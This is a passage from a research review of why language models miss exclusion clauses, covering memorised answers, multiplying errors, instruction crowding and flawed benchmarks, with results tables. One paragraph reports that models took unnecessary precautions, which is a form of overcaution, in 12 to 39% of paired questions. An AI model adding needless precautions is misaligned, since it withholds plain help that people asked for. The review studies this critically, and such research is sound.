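Most items returned within 30 days qualify for a refund, so a model that learned from past decisions will have seen mostly refunds. On this account, the clause excluding clearance items makes the model less likely to grant a refund but doesn't rule one out.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Most models said to walk, although the car has to be there. The rule is in effect "walk if it's close, unless you need the car with you", and the model has to supply the exclusion clause itself.

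The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated a score for seven open models:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive).

One experiment scored models' preference between walking and driving to a car wash and to a coffee shop at different distances, with positive scores favouring walking. Only the car-wash trip requires the car. If that requirement settled the question, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, it was roughly the coffee-shop score minus a constant, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model. In six models, the preference for walking short distances outweighed that constant, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

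The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly answered that one should drive, but its scores followed the same pattern. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score favoured walking only slightly (0.9), so subtracting about 2.5 was enough to change the answer to driving. Someone who saw only its answers would think that it had understood the constraint better than the other models.

Riddles give more direct evidence that a memorised answer gets in the way. One asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered such riddles to remove the trick, in this case by changing the second "Friday" to "Monday". Without extended reasoning, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered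 ones. People got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. Multiplied errors seem unlikely to cause this, since the altered riddles need less reasoning. Similarly, *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that 11 models often gave stock solutions to altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Reasoning does not always prevent this. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that o3 and Qwen3-32B also fell back on familiar solutions when a problem's conditions had changed.

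This explanation fits the negation results well, including Rana's finding that models break a prohibition more often under high semantic pressure. It fits the spacecraft law less well, because the law is invented, so a model could not have learned from past decisions under it.

It also doesn't easily explain cases where models are too cautious. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differed in one fact, such as whether the person was moving a couch or a lamp. All ten models they tested took unnecessary precautions (12 to 39% of the time) more often than they omitted necessary ones (at most 20%). Claude Opus 4.6 never omitted a necessary precaution but took an unnecessary one 18% of the time. The explanation could still hold if caution has become the usual answer. To test this, researchers have to measure the model's preference before they add the exclusion, as Rana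 did, because the explanation predicts nothing if "usual" just means whichever answer the model gives.

### Stating and applying a rule as separate abilities

A model can learn to state a rule by training on textbooks, and learn to decide cases by training on records of past decisions. If training builds these abilities separately, a model may have one without the other. Fascendini and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A", so what a model learns can depend on how its training text presents the information.

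If stating a rule and applying it are separate abilities, each should sometimes occur without the other, and both patterns appear. The models in the potemkin study defined concepts correctly but misjudged examples, while Qwen3-32B recorded the steps of sums incorrectly but still got the answers right.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles and then gave them the algorithm. The models still failed at about the same point, which suggests that not knowing the method wasn't the main problem. However, small errors could explain this equally well, because moving eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, and a model can make a mistake on any of them.

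Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, measured how relevant a model's reasoning was to the instruction it then followed or broke. For instructions that involve counting or coordinating parts of an answer, relevance had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). Among these instructions, relevance was highest where the model failed with reasoning on but succeeded with it off, so the models were probably not just forgetting the instruction. However, the relevance scores came from a small program built to rank search results, which measures whether reasoning is on topic but not whether it is correct.

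This explanation comes close to merely restating the gap. *BrainBench* (2026) argues that models know a car must be present at a car wash but fail to use that knowledge because a more common pattern takes over. In that account, the common pattern is the explanation, and the separation between knowing and using is what it explains. The *KLEAR* results also count against a strong version of the separation explanation, since supplying the relevant knowledge corrected most of the errors in which a model had supposedly already stated the right rule.

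A direct test would be to teach one copy of a model some invented rules by stating them, and another copy the same rules through decided cases. If stating a rule and applying it are separate abilities, the first copy should recite the rules but decide cases badly, and the second should do the reverse.

### Small errors that multiply

Suppose that applying a rule takes six steps and a model gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all six right in

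0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

of cases. It would look reliable on every step and still decide about one case in six wrongly. No special weakness with exclusions is needed, only the fact that exclusions make rules longer. The idea has a history: according to *Confidently Wrong*, Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that models did worse as tasks got deeper, even when they could do each step.

*Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu et al., August 2026) allows a rough check. Yu and colleagues put 1,000 invented rules in the prompt. Some questions needed one rule, others needed two to eight rules applied separately, and others needed a chain of two to four links, where each conclusion was the starting point for the next. The last column below is a calculation of how the chains would score if each link succeeded as often as a single rule.

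| Model and form of the rules | One rule | Several separate rules | Chains | Chains, if errors only multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain English | 80.0% | 91.1% | 46.7% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain English | 83.0% | 86.0% | 64.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5, logical notation | 98.0% | 85.9% | 35.3% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logical notation | 90.0% | 91.2% | 51.3% | 73% |

Multiplication predicts performance on the plain-English chains fairly well, but the models did much worse than it predicts on the chains in logical notation. The number of rules can't be the whole problem either, because in three of the four rows the models did better with several separate rules than with one. Needing one conclusion to find the next rule lowered their performance. A question about a forest doesn't mention fire, so a model must work out that entering the forest starts a fire before it can tell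 that rules about fire are relevant.

GPT-5.1 and two other models averaged between 74 and 90% across all question types when the prompt contained only the necessary rules. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding and applying the right rules in a large set. Their rules are plain "if–then" statements, but an exclusion can be just as hard to find. In the spacecraft law, for example, the clause about orbital missions matters only once the reader has worked out that the age exemption applies.

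Small random errors also can't explain mistakes that a model repeats every time. A model with an 83% chance of success on each attempt would almost never fail 70 times in a row, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the spacecraft cases in March 2026. *Confidently Wrong* calculates that the model's true success rate on those cases was very probably below 4.2%. A step could still succeed in 97% of cases and fail every time in the other 3%, so errors might multiply across cases even if they aren't random within each one.

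Asking the model three times and taking the majority verdict is an easy way to test whether its errors are random slips. If they are, accuracy would rise from 83% to about 92%, but it would stay the same if the model makes the same mistake every time.

*The Illusion of Thinking* reports another result that doesn't fit a constant error rate. Models sometimes failed at an earlier move in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one. If each move carried the same risk of error, having more moves left would not make an early failure more likely.

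Of the earlier cases, the insurance claims fit this explanation best, because GPT-5.6 Sol judged every rule in a claim correctly about as often as we would expect if its errors on each rule were independent. But the model did little better than guessing on one exclusion rule, so not every step was easy.

### A fact that the case leaves out

A model that approves the refund request in the customer's letter may understand the clearance clause but not have checked whether it applied. This explanation fits the results on hospital notes, where Qwen Flash usually treated missing information as a "no". It also fits any clinic visit where a patient with depression doesn't mention an old manic episode. It can't explain the spacecraft errors or the tramadol case, because the model had the deciding fact in both.

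Models can recognise a missing fact when someone asks about it directly. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated a long description of a fictional universe and asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for details that the description never gave. No model invented a detail in any of the 5,760 answers.

That result is slightly inflated because Eliav counted any refusal to answer as correct. With the longest text, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 90% of another set of questions, so it may not have been checking for the detail at all. With the shortest text, it declined none of those questions, so its perfect score at that length is better evidence that it was checking.

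Qwen Flash did much worse on the hospital notes, perhaps because "no" is a natural answer to a question about symptoms but not to one about a star's name. The refund letter is harder still, because the model has to check clearance without being asked about it. The error there may begin one step earlier, when the model fails to identify that the clause could matter.

The ambiguous cases in *MENTALBENCH* can't test this explanation, because the models had no way to get the missing fact. A better test would let the model look up the lamp's order record. If missing facts are the cause, models that open the record should decide correctly, and most of the errors should come from models that never opened it.

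### Too many instructions at once

A shop's full policy might contain 80 rules, and a model could lose track of the clearance clause among them. But models can break more rules when they have more to follow even if the instructions don't crowd one another out. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models followed individual instructions at a fairly steady rate as the number grew, while the share of answers that followed all of them fell. A steady rate below 100% is enough to produce that fall, because each added instruction is another chance to fail.

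Crowding means that each instruction becomes harder to follow as others are added. Eliav's results suggest that this happens. Models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules about length, wording and required or forbidden words. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of essays that met every rule was:

| Number of rules | Observed | Expected at the error rate seen with 10 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% |
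| 20 | 75.0% | 88% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% |

All five models scored at or near zero by 80 rules. The task itself may explain some of this, since fitting dozens of required words into an essay of fixed length is hard for anyone.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so that no rule makes another harder to satisfy. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy on each replacement fell below 95%, and about half as many at the highest density of replacements. This is cleaner evidence of crowding than tests whose rules interfere with each other, but it comes from one old model.

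Kutomanov also reviews IFScale, a 2025 study which tested 20 models on including up to 500 specified words in a business report. When given 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them, and most errors at high word counts were omissions. That places the problem at the start of the process, where the model has to recall the clause. In a 2026 study by Mittal, also in the review, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. Adding a second task made models worse at following format instructions in general but hardly affected their compliance with prohibitions. The result for prohibitions may not apply to exclusion clauses, because a model can obey "don't use commas" by leaving commas out but has to check a fact to apply the clearance clause.

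*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) revisits the car wash puzzle. A reasoning template that produced the right answer every time in a 10-line prompt did so only 0 to 30% of the time in a 60-line one. The result comes from a single puzzle, and a longer prompt changes more than the number of instructions.

Crowding is consistent with the result in *RuleWeaver* that a shorter list of rules helped MiniMax-M2.7 find the ones it needed. It poorly explains failures on "What is not the capital of Spain?", because the question is too short for anything to crowd out the "not".

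### Faulty questions, formats and answer keys

Some of the measured gap isn't real. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test built from school maths problems. Adding one supposedly irrelevant statement to each problem cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%, and many people took this as proof that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

A re-run in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the altered problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new statements, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 problems. Accuracy fell much as it had before, but GPT-5.5 later classified only 117 of the statements as truly irrelevant. On the problems with those statements, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

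Many of the rejected statements would have misled a careful person too. One such statement, in a basketball problem, was that a review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers. Anyone working out his total would account for the change, but the answer key did not reflect it.

The re-run also has weaknesses. Filtering may have removed the most tempting statements along with the ambiguous ones. The two auditor models often disagreed, one keeping 12% of the statements and the other 36%, but the drop disappeared with either one's filtering. The re-run provides little evidence about missed exclusions, because a model that acts on an irrelevant fact is making something like a false exclusion.

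Automatic grading also causes errors. Li and colleagues found that a judge model that had been told about the hidden constraint marked nearly every correct answer wrong when the constraint had been removed. Poor grading can also hide failures. Kutomanov reports that in *When Instructions Multiply*, a judge model marked 65.7% of answers as following all ten instructions, while a program found that only 21.3% did.

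*MENTALBENCH* showed that answer format also matters, since its models did well on resolved cases once they were told to choose only one diagnosis. But faulty tests can't explain the whole gap. Fascendini and colleagues accepted alternative answers that made sense, and the models still did much worse on the altered riddles. Li and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer. Nine of the ten models were still worse than the raters at distinguishing the two versions of a question, although selecting questions by the raters' own answers favored the raters.

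### Whether more reasoning helps

If models make slips or fall back on habit, reasoning before they answer should give them a chance to catch the mistake. But *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found in a test of 15 models that reasoning could make them worse at following instructions, and *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that longer reasoning did more harm. The second paper suggests that reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer, which would be a form of crowding.

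Senthil Kumar made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. On 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as writing exactly 100 words, reasoning lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Three of four Hunyuan models improved with reasoning, and the fourth stayed the same. Although these average changes were small, between 10 and 24% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

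Reasoning tended to help with counting and coordinating parts of an answer and to hurt with exact form, where one stray punctuation mark can mean failure. Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the Qwen3 pattern partly reflects that sorting. The pattern also held clearly in the Hunyuan models, which are the real test. Reasoning added 11 to 20 points there on counting and coordination and took away 5 to 10 on exact form. In the Qwen3 models, most of the loss on exact form disappeared when the comparison was limited to answers of similar length.

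Applying an exclusion clause is more like coordination than exact form, because the model has to keep track of a condition and change the outcome when it applies. Reasoning should therefore help. *PHANTOM RECALL* found that prompting models to think improved their answers to altered puzzles but did not close the gap.

### An experiment to separate habit from accumulated errors

When a model misses an exclusion, it gives the usual answer, which could result from either habit or a random slip. For example, if a refund policy excludes clearance items, a model might refund one because it usually grants refunds or because it accidentally skipped the clause. Researchers therefore can't tell the two explanations apart just by showing that models make more mistakes on excluded cases.

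Researchers could test these explanations by independently varying the strength of the usual answer and the number of steps needed to apply the exclusion. They could use pairs of refund letters that differ only in whether the returned lamp was on clearance. In some pairs, other details should make a refund seem obvious, for example that the customer returned the lamp unopened the next day. In others, the customer returns the lamp on day 29 without its box, which the rule allows but makes a refund seem less natural. The researchers would measure how strongly the model favours a refund for each letter before adding the clearance clause. They would also vary the work needed to apply the clause, from reading the word "clearance" to looking up an item number in a list and checking the date of the sale.

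If errors only multiplied, accuracy would fall from about 91% with three steps to 83% with six, equally for both kinds of letter. If habit were the cause, accuracy on clearance items would be lower for the unopened lamp even with the same number of steps, and extra steps would have little effect. Running each letter ten times would show whether the model makes the same mistake every time.

In 19 scenarios, Li and colleagues weakened the cue that favoured the usual answer while keeping the hidden constraint the same, and average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3%. This supports the habit explanation, but they did not vary the number of steps. Extra steps might cause the most errors where the usual answer is strongest, because a model that loses track of a rule may fall back on the answer it would have given without the rule. In that case, shortening the rule would reduce errors even though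 habit determines which wrong answer the model gives.
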